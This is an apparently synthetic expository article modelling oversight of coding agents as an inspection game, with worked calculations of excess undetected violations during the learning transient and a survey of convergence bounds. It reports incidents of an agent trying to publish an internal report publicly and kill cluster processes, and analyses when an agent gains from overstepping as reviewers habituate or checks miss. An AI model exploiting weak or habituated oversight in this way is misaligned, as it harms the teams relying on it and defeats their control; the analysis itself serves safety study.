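# Unsafe behavior before human oversight and AI behavior settle into equilibrium

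## What an equilibrium claim about oversight leaves out

Researchers model the oversight of AI systems using game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. An AI system may act in ways its users would not accept, and a person or team decides how much of its work to check, weighing the time checking takes against the risk of harm from unchecked work. Once an analyst has written down what each side stands to gain or lose, they can calculate an equilibrium, a pair of behaviors from which neither side gains by changing its own behavior alone. They can then predict how often the AI system will overstep and how often somebody will catch it. But an equilibrium describes behavior after the two sides have finished adapting to each other, so it leaves out the start of a new deployment, when they are still adapting.

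Coding agents are programs that use a language model to read a code base, edit files and run commands by themselves. They are becoming common. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with activity by such agents has more than doubled since late 2025. A software team that starts using one does not know at first which of its actions need review. Most are harmless, like listing a folder or running the tests, but a few are not. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes some from inside the company. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, late in a long session, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster. An automated check stopped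 both. Without it, somebody would have had to spot them among many routine requests.

The team also has no experience to go on when it first decides how much to check, so its choice is largely a guess. Claude Code used to ask by default for approval before running a command or modifying a file, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who over time stopped paying close attention to what they approved. Since August 2026, new sessions on the individual and team plans have started in a mode where a classifier model reviews actions and allows or blocks them. Users can go back to manual approval or turn the prompts off altogether.

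### The basic terms

The *overseer* is the person or team that decides whether to check an AI system's actions. A *violation* is an action by the system that the overseer would have stopped if they had examined it, such as trying to publish an internal report. An *undetected violation* is one that takes effect because nobody checked it or the check missed it. The *check rate* is the share of the system's actions that the overseer examines. Clicking "approve" without reading does not count as examining, so a team that reads 50 of 1,000 commands and approves the rest unread has a check rate of 5 percent.

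A *game* consists of players, the actions each can take, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In the simplest version of the team's case, the team can check or skip the check and the agent can comply or overstep, which makes four combinations. The agent's payoff stands for whatever its training reinforces, or whatever leads its operators to keep one version of it and drop another, so the agent doesn't need to want or intend anything.

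An *equilibrium* here always means a Nash equilibrium, a pair of behaviors in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. If the overseer does a and the AI side does b, with payoffs U₁ and U₂ respectively, the pair is an equilibrium when U₁(a′, b) ≤ U₁(a, b) for every alternative a′ and U₂(a, b′) ≤ U₂(a, b) for every alternative b′. A behavior can be a single action or a frequency. For example, it is an equilibrium if the team checks 5 percent of commands, the agent oversteps once in a thousand commands, and neither would do better by changing its own rate. Some of those violations will get through and cause harm for as long as the equilibrium lasts.

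A *learning rule* is the procedure by which a player changes its behavior in response to past results. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, use one of the simplest. Each player assigns every option a number called a propensity, and chooses each option with probability proportional to its propensity. When an option earns the player x, its propensity goes up by x. Suppose a reviewer starts with a propensity of 5 for checking and 5 for skipping, and an uneventful skip is worth 1 in saved time. After one such skip, the chance of skipping next time rises from 50 percent to 6/11, or about 55 percent. If both propensities had started at 50, the chance would have risen only to about 50.5 percent. Learning under this rule is fast at first and slow later, a pattern that psychologists find widely in people and animals.

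The *transient* is the period from the start of the interaction until behavior stays close to its long-run pattern. If the team's check rate varies for six weeks and then stays near 5 percent, the transient lasted six weeks. Its length is the *settling time*, which means little without a unit because six weeks might be thirty working days or tens of thousands of agent actions. *Excess harm* is the harm during the transient beyond what equilibrium behavior would have caused over the same period. A *restart* is a change, such as a new model or a new reviewer, that makes one or both sides begin adapting again.

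It also matters whether a claim concerns *current play* (what the players do now) or *average play* (the average of everything they have done so far), because a theorem may bound only one of them. A reviewer who checked nothing for fifty days and everything for the next fifty has an average check rate of 50 percent and a current rate of 100 percent.

### Why a limit does not constrain the beginning

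Results about learning in games are often stated as limits. If h(t) is the harm in round t and H is the harm per round at equilibrium, then "harm converges to H" means that for any margin, however small, there is some round T after which h(t) stays within that margin of H. T can be arbitrarily large, and the harm in earlier rounds can take any value, so changing the first million values of h(t) would leave the limit at H.

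The same theorem about the limit can be true of two systems that cause very different amounts of harm before they reach it. For example, two teams might each have three undetected violations a day until their agents settle at one a day. If the first team's agents settle after 10 days, it has 20 excess violations. If the second team's agents take 300 days, it has 600.

Restating the claim as a long-run average does not close the gap. Six hundred extra violations spread over n days add 600/n to the daily average, and that shrinks toward zero as n grows. But if the slower team's deployment ends after a year, it has averaged about 2.6 undetected violations a day, where the equilibrium prediction was one. (The error can also run the other way. A team that starts out very careful may suffer less than H per day at first. A limit gives no information about the early rounds, which is different from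 evidence that they are dangerous.)

*Path to Stochastic Stability* (Jaleel and Shamma, 2018) compares two learning rules that share a steady state but behave differently before reaching it. The paper simulates fifteen sensors that can each switch on or off, with payoffs that reward covering ground and penalize using energy. Under one rule, a randomly chosen sensor compares all its options and usually takes the best. Under the other, it compares its present setting with a single random alternative. Both rules include some noise, meaning occasional moves to a worse option, and both provably spend the same share of time in each configuration in the long run. Over twenty short runs, the sensors first reached an equilibrium after about 43 rounds on average under the rule that compares every option, and after about 64 under the pairwise rule. However, the pairwise rule found the best configuration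 in three of the runs, and the other rule found it in only one. At the same low noise level, a longer simulation of a million rounds did not reach the best configuration under either rule, although theory predicts it as the long-run outcome when noise is small.

The logical point carries over to oversight, but these round counts don't. The sensors share a goal, while an overseer and an AI system have partly opposed ones. Jaleel and Shamma also concluded that because such processes converge slowly, their behavior in the short and medium run matters as much as in the long run, particularly for engineered systems with a limited lifetime. A coding agent that its maker will replace also has a limited lifetime.

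### Short, medium and long run

Economists ran into the same problem in the early 1990s, when they tried to explain what people do in laboratory games. In *Muddling Through*, Binmore and Samuelson (1994) separated four horizons. In the short run, behavior stays close to where it started. In the medium run, it begins to respond to payoffs. In the long run, it may reach an equilibrium, and the starting point determines which one. In the ultralong run, random shocks move the system from one equilibrium to another until the starting point no longer matters. They argued that the appropriate analysis depends on the horizon, and that an ultralong-run result is more or less interesting depending on how long it takes to come true. They also noted that other economists write "long-run" for what they call ultralong, so a safety claim that uses the phrase could mean either, and readers need to know which.

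*Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) adds that the starting point comes from norms people carry over from familiar situations that resemble the new one. The software team would presumably start by reviewing the agent the way they review a colleague.

The test case in this literature was the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or refuses, leaving both with nothing. In the standard predicted equilibrium, the proposer gets all or nearly all of the money. Roth and Erev compared this game with a market game in which several buyers bid for one object, where theory also predicts that one side gets nearly everything. Subjects in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States played ten rounds. By the tenth, the market game had reached its predicted equilibrium in all four countries. In the ultimatum game, proposers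 in the United States and Slovenia still most commonly demanded an even split, and in Israel the most common demand had risen only to 60 percent.

Roth and Erev traced the difference to the speed at which each side learns. A proposer who asks for too much and is refused loses a lot, so proposers learn moderation quickly. A responder who turns down a tiny share loses almost nothing, so responders learn only slowly to accept it. By the time they might have learned, few proposers are making such offers. In one version of their model, play in the ultimatum game almost stops changing by round 100, though it does come near the predicted equilibrium by about round 1,000,000. Somebody watching at round 200 could easily mistake the stable behavior for the equilibrium.

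Gale and colleagues found the same trap in their simulations, with 40 units to divide. In one setting, the shares of proposers making each offer had stopped changing, to five decimal places, after roughly twelve chances to revise per simulated player. The most common offer at that point was 9 units. When the simulation continued until the shares had stopped changing to fifteen decimal places, the most common offer was 1 unit.

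Roth and Erev thought that most observed economic behavior belongs to the medium run. None of the annual labor markets that Roth and his co-authors had studied went more than fifty years, or fifty rounds, without a change large enough to make it a different game (a restart, in the terms used here). Roth and Erev added that once learning becomes very slow, small forces missing from the model can dominate, so its long-run predictions deserve less trust. Gale and colleagues agreed that much experimental data shows the medium run, but thought theory was more likely to succeed with the long run, because long-run predictions often depend only on broad features of the learning process, while medium-run predictions depend on its fine details.

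That is a fair warning about how well theorists can predict behavior before equilibrium, and it applies to oversight, where nobody knows the exact learning rule of either side. A safety assessment should still cover this period, because harm occurs then whether or not anyone can predict it. Where prediction depends on fine details, the assessor has to measure them.

### Two shapes of transient

Scrutiny can approach its long-run level from below or from above, and the two cases call for different worries.

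When scrutiny starts too low and rises, the harm comes early. The team does not check actions that it does not yet know are risky, and starts checking them only after something goes wrong. Automated checks can also improve over time. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Claude Code's classifier with synthetic examples of misbehavior, and the share of attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. If the AI adapts faster than the overseer, weak checking can reinforce violations before anyone has learned to look for them. Measurements from the first weeks will then overstate the long-run harm.

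When scrutiny starts high and then declines, early measurements overstate how well oversight works later. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these numbers in support of its own automated alternative, and the testers were not working on their own code, so the rates may differ in ordinary use. The decline is consistent with other evidence. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers approve more agent-written code as they gain experience.

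A decline of this kind may be *habituation*, meaning that it was caused by repeated uneventful reviews rather than evidence of safety. If the check rate starts above its equilibrium level and stops falling when it gets there, the equilibrium forecast overestimates early harm. But nothing about habituation makes the decline stop at that level. If the check rate keeps falling, harm will exceed the forecast later, perhaps after a successful pilot has persuaded everyone that the arrangement works.

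As users gain experience, they can approve fewer actions step by step but intervene more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let about 20 percent of their sessions run with every action approved automatically, and that experienced users grant more freedom still. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which covers the same research, reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. Whether oversight as a whole has weakened depends on how many violations step-by-step approval and intervention each catch, which a single check rate doesn't measure.

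Someone who has to judge whether an equilibrium claim covers a real deployment therefore needs answers to these questions, in this order:

1. Who are the players, what can each do, what does each gain or lose by it, and which equilibrium follows?
2. How long can the two sides take to reach it, in what unit, and does the answer concern current play or average play?
3. How many violations occur along the way when both sides learn at once?
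4. How fast does the scrutiny of real reviewers change, and in which direction?
5. How fast does the AI side change, and what makes it start again?
6. How much excess harm does that add up to over the planned life of the deployment?
7. What would reduce the harm before behavior settles?
8. What observation would show that behavior has settled, and has not just slowed down?

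## Setting up the oversight game and computing the cost of a slow start

The *inspection game* is the usual model for situations where one side may break a rule and the other must spend resources to check. It goes back to work on arms-control treaties in the 1960s. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes later applications to tax audits, pollution and quality control in supply chains. The software team and its coding agent fit this model once an analyst has assigned numbers to their payoffs.

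### The game and its equilibrium

The following numbers are only an example. The agent gains 1 from an undetected violation, loses 4 if the team catches it, and gets 0 for complying. The team loses 1 for each check and 20 for each undetected violation. If it catches a violation, it loses only the 1 for the check.

| | Agent complies | Agent violates |
|---|---|---|
| Team checks | agent 0, team −1 | agent −4, team −1 |
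| Team skips the check | agent 0, team 0 | agent 1, team −20 |

Each round is one task with one chance to overstep. Each side's payoffs are in its own unit, so one side's 20 can't be compared with the other's 4.

No cell of this table is an equilibrium. If the team skips, the agent does better by violating. If the agent violates, the team does better by checking, because it loses 1 instead of 20. If the team checks, the agent does better by complying, and if the agent complies, the team saves 1 by skipping. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) uses the same circular preferences to show that both sides must randomize in equilibrium.

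Let c be the check rate and v the violation rate, the share of tasks in which the agent violates. Violating gives the agent an average payoff of 1 × (1 − c) − 4 × c = 1 − 5c, and complying gives it 0. The agent will mix the two only if their average payoffs are equal, so c = 1/5 = 0.20. The team loses 1 when it checks, whatever the agent does, and an average of 20v when it skips the check, so it will mix only if v = 1/20 = 0.05. An undetected violation requires both a violation and a skipped check, so it occurs in 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 of tasks.

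Each side's equilibrium rate depends only on the other side's payoffs, so a heavier penalty for the agent does not reduce violations at equilibrium. Suppose that getting caught costs the agent 9 instead of 4. A check rate of 0.10 is now enough to remove the agent's incentive to violate, so the team checks half as often, and the violation rate stays at 0.05. Undetected violations rise slightly, to 0.045 per task. This result is the "central paradox" in the title of *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025).

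### A slow start

Now suppose the team doesn't know any of this and starts by checking 2 percent of tasks. It raises its check rate gradually towards 30 percent, so that after t tasks

c(t) = 0.30 − 0.28e^(−t/200).

The 200 is the *time constant*, the number of tasks in which the remaining gap shrinks to about 37 percent of its size. The agent violates in half of all tasks as long as the check rate is below 0.20, where violating pays, and stops when the check rate passes it. (The half is an assumption. An agent that always took the better-paying option would violate in every task, and the counts below would double.)

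The check rate reaches 0.20 when 0.28e^(−t/200) has fallen to 0.10, which gives

T = 200 × ln(0.28/0.10) ≈ 206 tasks.

The number of undetected violations up to that point is the violation rate times the share of unchecked tasks, added up over time:

∫₀ᵀ 0.5 × (1 − c(t)) dt = 0.5 × [0.70 × T + 200 × (0.28 − 0.10)] ≈ 0.5 × [144 + 36] ≈ 90.

At equilibrium, 206 tasks would have produced about 8 violations (0.04 × 206), so the slow start causes about 82 extra violations. In the team's own unit, which counts checks as well as damage, the total loss is about 1,830, compared with 206 at equilibrium.

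Very little of the improvement comes from catching violations. Over the 206 tasks, the agent violates about 103 times, while the team makes about 26 checks and catches 13 violations. The rate of undetected violations falls only from 0.49 per task at the start to 0.40 just before the threshold, then drops to zero because the agent no longer gains from violating. If the team finds out about violations only by checking, it also has just two or three checks to learn from after the first 50 tasks.

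The result changes with the time constant and the starting rate as follows.

| Starting check rate | Time constant (tasks) | Tasks until the check rate passes 0.20 | Undetected violations by then | Violations over the same tasks at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 51 | 23 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 200 | 206 | 90 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 800 | 824 | 360 | 33 |
| 0.10 | 200 | 139 | 59 | 6 |
| 0.15 | 200 | 81 | 33 | 3 |
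| 0.19 | 200 | 19 | 8 | 1 |

In every row, undetected violations occur at ten to eleven times the equilibrium rate until the check rate passes the threshold. The time this takes is proportional to the time constant, so a team that adapts four times as slowly suffers four times the harm. A higher starting rate helps only modestly until it gets close to the threshold. Starting at 10 percent, which is five times as much checking, still leaves about two thirds of the violations.

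The team's target check rate matters just as much. If the check rate were rising towards 0.21 instead of 0.30, it would take 589 tasks to pass 0.20, with about 250 undetected violations. If it were rising towards exactly 0.20, the equilibrium value, it would never reach it, and the agent would keep violating in half of all tasks. So a team that knows the equilibrium check rate and approaches it slowly from below is worse off than one that aims too high.

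A heavier penalty also reduces violations during the slow start. If the penalty for getting caught is 9, the agent stops once the check rate passes 0.10, which takes 67 tasks and about 32 undetected violations. The lighter penalty is slightly better at equilibrium, but it lets through almost three times as many violations during the slow start. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in laboratory studies with people, higher punishment reduces inspection, as the equilibrium predicts, but offenders respond to penalties more than it predicts.

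The example stops at task 206, but play has not settled by then. The agent complies while the check rate is above 20 percent, so harm is now below its equilibrium level, and about 2,050 more tasks without a violation would bring average harm down to 0.04. But a team that checks 30 percent of tasks and never finds a violation would save money by checking less, and once it checks fewer than 20 percent, the agent again gains by violating.

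### When both sides learn

To follow what happens next, both sides need a learning rule. Under the *replicator rule*, which comes from evolutionary biology, the share of an option grows in proportion to how much better it pays than the player's average. Violating pays 1 − 5c and the agent's average is v(1 − 5c), so violating beats the average by (1 − v)(1 − 5c). The same calculation for the team gives the second equation:

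dv/dt = ηv(1 − v)(1 − 5c)

dc/dt = ηc(1 − c)(20v − 1)

Here t counts tasks, and η is the speed of learning, which for now is the same on both sides. The rule can describe a population in which successful behavior spreads, or two individuals who learn by reinforcement. *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujimoto and Kaneko, 2019) uses an extended version to describe two individuals. It assumes that strategies change much more slowly than the players play rounds, so that each player can judge accurately what an action earns. This assumption doesn't fit a team that changes its policy after one bad incident.

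The equations make play go in circles. When checks are rare, violations increase. Once they exceed 5 percent of tasks, checking pays and the check rate rises. Once that exceeds 20 percent, violations fall, and when they have dropped below 5 percent the team loses interest in checking, which starts the cycle again. Nothing pulls play inwards along the way. With these payoffs the quantity

v(1 − v)¹⁹ × c(1 − c)⁴

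never changes as play proceeds, as one can confirm by differentiating its logarithm. It is largest at the equilibrium. Play that starts elsewhere therefore stays on a closed loop around the equilibrium and returns to its starting point. Ishikawa and Fontanari give the general formula, and Agarwal and colleagues, who use the same game to model the training of language models, likewise note that the equilibrium is in general not a stable attractor.

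The width of the loop depends on where play starts. If the violation rate starts at its equilibrium value of 0.05 and the check rate starts at 0.10, half its equilibrium value, the check rate swings between 0.10 and 0.33 and the rate of undetected violations between about 0.02 and 0.07 per task. If the check rate starts at 0.02, as in the slow start, it later climbs to 0.58, and undetected violations range from about 0.004 to 0.15 per task. A team that observed only part of this wider loop could see anything from a tenth of the equilibrium rate of undetected violations to almost four times that rate.

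Over a complete cycle, however, the average is exactly the equilibrium rate. The proof takes a few lines. The second equation is equivalent to

d/dt ln(c/(1 − c)) = η(20v − 1).

After a complete cycle c is back where it started, so the left side has added up to zero. The average of 20v − 1 must then be zero as well, and the average violation rate is 0.05. That isn't enough by itself, because an undetected violation is a joint event, and the average of a product can differ from the product of the averages. If violations happened mostly while nobody was checking, more of them would get through. But the first equation gives

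d/dt ln(1 − v) = −ηv(1 − 5c),

which also adds up to zero over a cycle. So the average of v × c is one fifth of the average of v, or 0.01, and the average of v(1 − c) is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. *Learning Dynamics and the Co-Evolution of Competing Sexual Species* (2017) proves a related result for another game with two options per player: along a periodic replicator path, the long-run frequencies of joint outcomes form a correlated equilibrium, a generalization of the Nash equilibrium in which the players' choices may be linked.

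The same two equations show what happens when somebody stops counting partway. Over any stretch of play, the number of undetected violations beyond 0.04 per task is

[0.04 × (change in ln(c/(1 − c))) − 0.2 × (change in ln(1 − v))] / η.

The number of undetected violations above or below the equilibrium level depends only on the check rate at the start and end of the period. On the wider of the two loops with η = 0.01, there are about 17 more undetected violations than at equilibrium while the check rate climbs from 0.02 to 0.58, and 17 fewer while it falls back. If a new model arrives at the top of the climb and the adjustment starts again, the team never gets the reduction that would have offset the excess. With η = 0.001, the excess is about 170. Narrow loops take roughly 7.2/η tasks to complete, or 720 tasks at η = 0.01, and very wide ones take longer, so a short deployment can easily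 end within the first cycle.

Average play can match the equilibrium even if play never repeats. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) applies the log-odds argument to a game in which replicator play is chaotic. As long as every rate stays away from 0 and 1, the log-odds stay bounded, so their contribution to the average shrinks to zero, as does that of the slower team's 600 extra violations. The theorem doesn't cover play at any given moment.

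### Cycles in small populations

The replicator equations describe infinitely large populations, where chance has no effect. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated finite populations of citizens, who may commit a crime, and inspectors, who may inspect. In each step, a randomly chosen citizen and a randomly chosen inspector each compare their latest payoff with that of a random peer. Anyone whose peer did better copies the peer's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. As the populations grow, this process approaches the replicator equations, up to a factor for the relative speed of the two sides. The team's game corresponds to a gain from crime of 1, a penalty of 5 (the lost gain plus the 4), an inspection cost of 1 and a reward of 20 for a catch.

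The paper confirms that, in the large-population limit, the average crime and inspection rates over a cycle equal the equilibrium rates, whatever the penalty. But the penalty strongly affects how far the rates swing. If there is one inspector for every ten citizens, and half of the citizens commit crimes and half of the inspectors inspect at the start, a very high penalty lets crime peak at almost 100 percent. The peak is lowest when the equilibrium inspection rate equals the starting rate. A heavy penalty is therefore a poor choice for limiting the worst stretch of a cycle in this setting, although it helped in the slow start, where the check rate rose on a fixed schedule and did not react to the agent.

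In finite populations, the cycles don't last. Random fluctuations eventually eliminate one of the two strategies on each side, and an eliminated strategy can't return because the players only copy each other. Ishikawa and Fontanari ran 100,000 simulations per setting, with 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors in the main experiment. Crime almost always died out when the penalty was very high, because the cycle then passes so close to zero crime that chance removes the last offenders. It also died out when the penalty was barely above the gain from crime, because inspecting then tends to take over the whole inspector population first. Crime was most likely to take over the citizen population at intermediate penalties.

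Their result for very few inspectors is the most worrying for oversight. A small inspector population changes its behavior much faster than a large citizen population. If crime starts below the level at which inspection is worthwhile, all inspectors quickly stop inspecting and crime spreads to everybody. If crime starts above that level, all inspectors start inspecting and crime dies out. In the team's game, that level is 5 percent. An agent that oversteps in 2 percent of tasks during the first weeks could therefore be more dangerous in the long run than one that oversteps in 20 percent, because the team stops checking while overstepping is still too rare to make checking worthwhile.

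A real team can start checking again after an incident, but the simulated inspectors cannot. The simulation also relies on populations of reviewers and agents that imitate their peers, whereas a single reviewer working with a single agent has no peers to imitate. One strategy taking over completely is therefore probably an artifact of the simulation, but an uneventful start can remove the checks even without imitation. Ishikawa and Fontanari caution that with only two inspectors, the smallest number they simulated, chance effects are too strong for a clean explanation.

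Other versions of the game don't always cycle. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who can monitor an AI developer and can reduce their monitoring after a run of good experiences. Under the replicator equations, when safe AI gives users a benefit of 4, the outcome depends on the cost of monitoring. When that cost is low, developers quickly converge to safe behavior. At a cost of 0.5, play oscillates, and safe development falls from nearly universal towards zero before it recovers. At a cost of 1, users at first adopt without monitoring, developers exploit this, and adoption collapses. So even predicting whether developers converge to safe behavior, play oscillates or adoption collapses requires knowing the cost of monitoring.

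### The assumptions behind the numbers

These calculations assume that the agent responds to the check rate. If it doesn't, the equilibrium disappears. Suppose the agent commits violations by mistake in 3 percent of tasks, regardless of oversight. A check then saves the team 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 on average and costs 1, so the team does best by never checking and accepting 0.03 undetected violations per task. If the violation rate were fixed at 6 percent, the team would do best by checking every task. In the slow start, if the agent kept committing violations in half of all tasks, a check rate of 0.30 would leave 0.35 undetected violations per task.

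Whether AI systems respond in this way is disputed. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) objects that classical game theory gives every player beliefs and desires, an assumption that does not simply carry over to AI, so it uses evolutionary models instead. Agarwal and colleagues avoid the problem by calling an agent "incentivized" towards a behavior only when the training signal makes that behavior more likely. This definition works while training continues. When a deployed model is fixed, the response has to come from somewhere else, such as the next update or the operators' choice of which version to keep.

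The calculations also assume that the payoffs are known and that the overseer bears them. If the team believes it loses 5 from each undetected violation when it in fact loses 20, it becomes indifferent between checking and not checking at a violation rate of 0.20, and undetected violations settle at 0.16 per task, four times as many as before. If the agent loses only 1 when caught, the team has to check 50 percent of tasks before violating stops benefiting the agent, so a team aiming for 30 percent never deters violations.

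Agarwal and colleagues ran into a problem of this kind when they trained two copies of a small language model together, one to write code and the other to decide whether to challenge it with a test. Under one fixed set of rewards, the checker declined to challenge 99.7 percent of the time midway through training. They attribute this to correct solutions having become common enough to make checking unattractive. However, about 60 percent of answers on held-out problems were still wrong at the end of the run, hardly fewer than at the start. The rewards may also have contributed, since the checker received no penalty for staying silent about a wrong answer but lost 2 points for a malformed test and 1 for a false alarm. Its payoffs therefore differed from those of the people it was checking for, and the same may be true of an employee who reviews an agent's work and never hears about the consequences.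 The exact figures are weak evidence because they come from a single training run.

So far, every check has caught any violation present. Now suppose a check catches a violation with probability q. The agent then gains 1 − 5qc from violating, and a check saves the team 20qv, so both equilibrium rates are divided by q, as in Kolokoltsov and colleagues' general formula. With q = 0.5, the team checks 40 percent of tasks, the agent violates in 10 percent, and undetected violations double to 0.08 per task. If q is below 0.2, even checking every task doesn't deter the agent. Anthropic's paid testers had a catch rate of 13.6 percent, which counts commands they approved without reading. At that rate, this agent would still gain 1 − 5 × 0.136 = 0.32 per task from violating, even if the team checked every task.

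Imperfect checks do even more harm during the slow start than at equilibrium. With q = 0.8, the check rate has to reach 0.25, which takes about 345 tasks and allows about 149 undetected violations, compared with 90 for perfect checks. If q is two thirds or less, the threshold is at least 0.30, and a team whose check rate approaches 0.30 never reaches the threshold.

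## Bounding how long learning takes to reach equilibrium

The slow start took 206 tasks because the team's check rate followed an assumed schedule. Theorists who study learning in games try to bound the settling time without assuming a schedule. They pick a learning rule and a class of games, then prove either that play always gets close to equilibrium within some number of rounds (an upper bound) or that in at least one game it takes longer than some number (a lower bound). An upper bound can support a safety claim if it covers the deployment's game and is short enough to be useful. A lower bound shows only that settling can be slow, because play may settle much faster in other games in the same class.

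### What counts as close to equilibrium

Most bounds concern an *ε-equilibrium*, a pair of behaviors from which neither side could gain more than ε by changing only its own behavior. Theorists usually scale payoffs from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.1 means a tenth of the difference between a player's best and worst outcomes, which still allows a lot of harm.

In the software team's game, the team's payoffs span 20 units and the agent's span 5. With ε = 0.1, the team's payoff may fall up to 2 units short of what its best response would give, and the agent's up to 0.5. Suppose the team checks 10 percent of tasks and the agent violates in 16 percent. The team then loses 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.16 × 20 = 2.98 per task. Checking every task would reduce the loss to 1, a gain of 1.98. The agent earns 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08 per task and could earn 0.5 by always violating, a gain of 0.42. Both gains are within the tolerances,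 yet 14.4 percent of tasks contain an undetected violation, which is 3.6 times the equilibrium rate. With ε = 0.01, the rate could not exceed about 5.1 percent.

Greater accuracy takes longer. Many upper bounds on the number of rounds are proportional to 1/ε², so reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the bound by 100, though actual play may reach that accuracy sooner.

Some bounds guarantee only that play comes close to equilibrium in at least one round before a deadline. They do not identify that round or guarantee that play stays close afterward, and they do not cover current or average play.

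### A favorable result for shared interests

The best-known upper bounds concern *Markov potential games*. In a Markov game, the players act repeatedly in a situation (the *state*) that their actions can change. A player's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy's *value* to the player is the expected sum of its payoffs, where a payoff t rounds ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now, for some discount factor γ below 1. The game is a Markov potential game if a single function Φ of everybody's policies tracks all the incentives. Whenever one player i changes its policy from π to π′ and the others keep theirs,

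Vᵢ(π′, others) − Vᵢ(π, others) = Φ(π′, others) − Φ(π, others).

The simplest case is a game in which all players receive the same payoff, and Φ is then their shared value.

*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) studies players who use *independent policy gradient*. Each player repeatedly shifts its own policy a little in the direction that most increases its own value, without knowing the other players' payoffs. In a potential game, these shifts together climb the function Φ, and each step raises Φ by at least a constant times the square of the step's length. Since Φ has a maximum, the sum of these squares is limited, so after T steps the shortest step so far is at most a constant divided by √T. When a step is very short, no player can gain much by changing policy, so the policies are an approximate equilibrium.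 Reaching an equilibrium where no player can gain more than ε therefore takes a number of steps proportional to 1/ε².

The number in front of 1/ε² can be huge. The full bound is

T = 16nγD²SAΦₘₐₓ / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²),

where n is the number of players, S the number of states, A the largest number of actions any player has and Φₘₐₓ the largest value of the potential. D measures how unevenly policies can visit the states. Take two players with two actions each in a single state, so that S and D are 1, and set Φₘₐₓ to 1 as well. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 576 million steps. With γ = 0.99, it is about 63 trillion.

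These steps also assume that each player knows exactly how a small change of policy would affect its value, but a real player has to estimate this from samples of its experience. For that case, Leonardos and colleagues prove a bound proportional to 1/ε⁶, under which ten times the accuracy takes up to a million times as many steps. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) lowers this to 1/ε⁵ in samples, or up to a hundred thousand times as many for the same gain in accuracy. It also removes the explicit dependence on the number of states, which matters for a coding agent because it almost never sees the same code base and session history twice.

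Leonardos and colleagues show that play is at an approximate equilibrium in at least one step before the deadline T, but it could slow down near one equilibrium and later move on to another. Ding and colleagues bound the average, over all steps, of the most any one player could gain by changing its policy. With exact gradients, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so the bound on the total grows in proportion to √T. Making a run 100 times as long therefore raises the bound on the total tenfold. A bound on the total is closer to what we need to estimate excess harm, although it measures the players' missed gains and not the damage from violations.

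Learning can be far faster than the bound suggests. Leonardos and colleagues simulated eight agents choosing among four locations, where crowding at one location moved everyone into a state with lower rewards. All ten runs reached the expected equilibrium with a step size more than 6,000 times larger than the theorem allows, though the agents did not converge consistently with steps ten times larger again. In another version, agents with different step sizes converged faster than agents with a common one. This is mildly encouraging for oversight, because a review team and an AI system are unlikely to learn at the same speed.

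However, the software team's game is not a potential game. If the agent complies and the team skips the check, the agent gains 1 by violating. The team then gains 19 by checking, the agent gains 4 by complying again, and the team gains 1 by skipping. Play is back where it started, but Φ would have had to rise by 25, which is impossible. Leonardos and colleagues also prove that every Markov potential game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, and the team's game has no such equilibrium.

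The favorable bound therefore applies where the two sides' interests largely coincide, for example when an agent oversteps by mistake and both sides do better once it learns to ask first. A model called the Oversight Game uses the potential-game result. Ding and colleagues note that the same gradient rule can fail in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because the players' policies can diverge instead of converging. They offer a modified rule that works in two-player games with either fully shared or fully opposed payoffs, even if the players don't know which kind they are in. Its average gap shrinks only like T^(−1/6), so ten times the accuracy can again take a million times as many steps.

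### Fictitious play

Shared interests don't guarantee fast learning under every learning rule. In *fictitious play*, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1949, each player counts how often the other has used each option so far and picks the best response to those frequencies. A reviewer is using fictitious play if they check whenever the agent's overall record is bad enough to justify it. In two-player zero-sum games and in potential games, the players' average play always converges to equilibrium eventually.

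Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, proved that "eventually" can be extremely late even for two players with the same payoff. Their construction is a table of payoffs that form a spiral. With four options each, both players receive the following:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
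| Row 2 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only equilibrium is the cell worth 7. Play starts at the 1 in the bottom left corner. The row player can improve to 2, then the column player to 3, the row player to 4, and so on around the spiral. At each cell along the way, only one player can improve, and always by 1.

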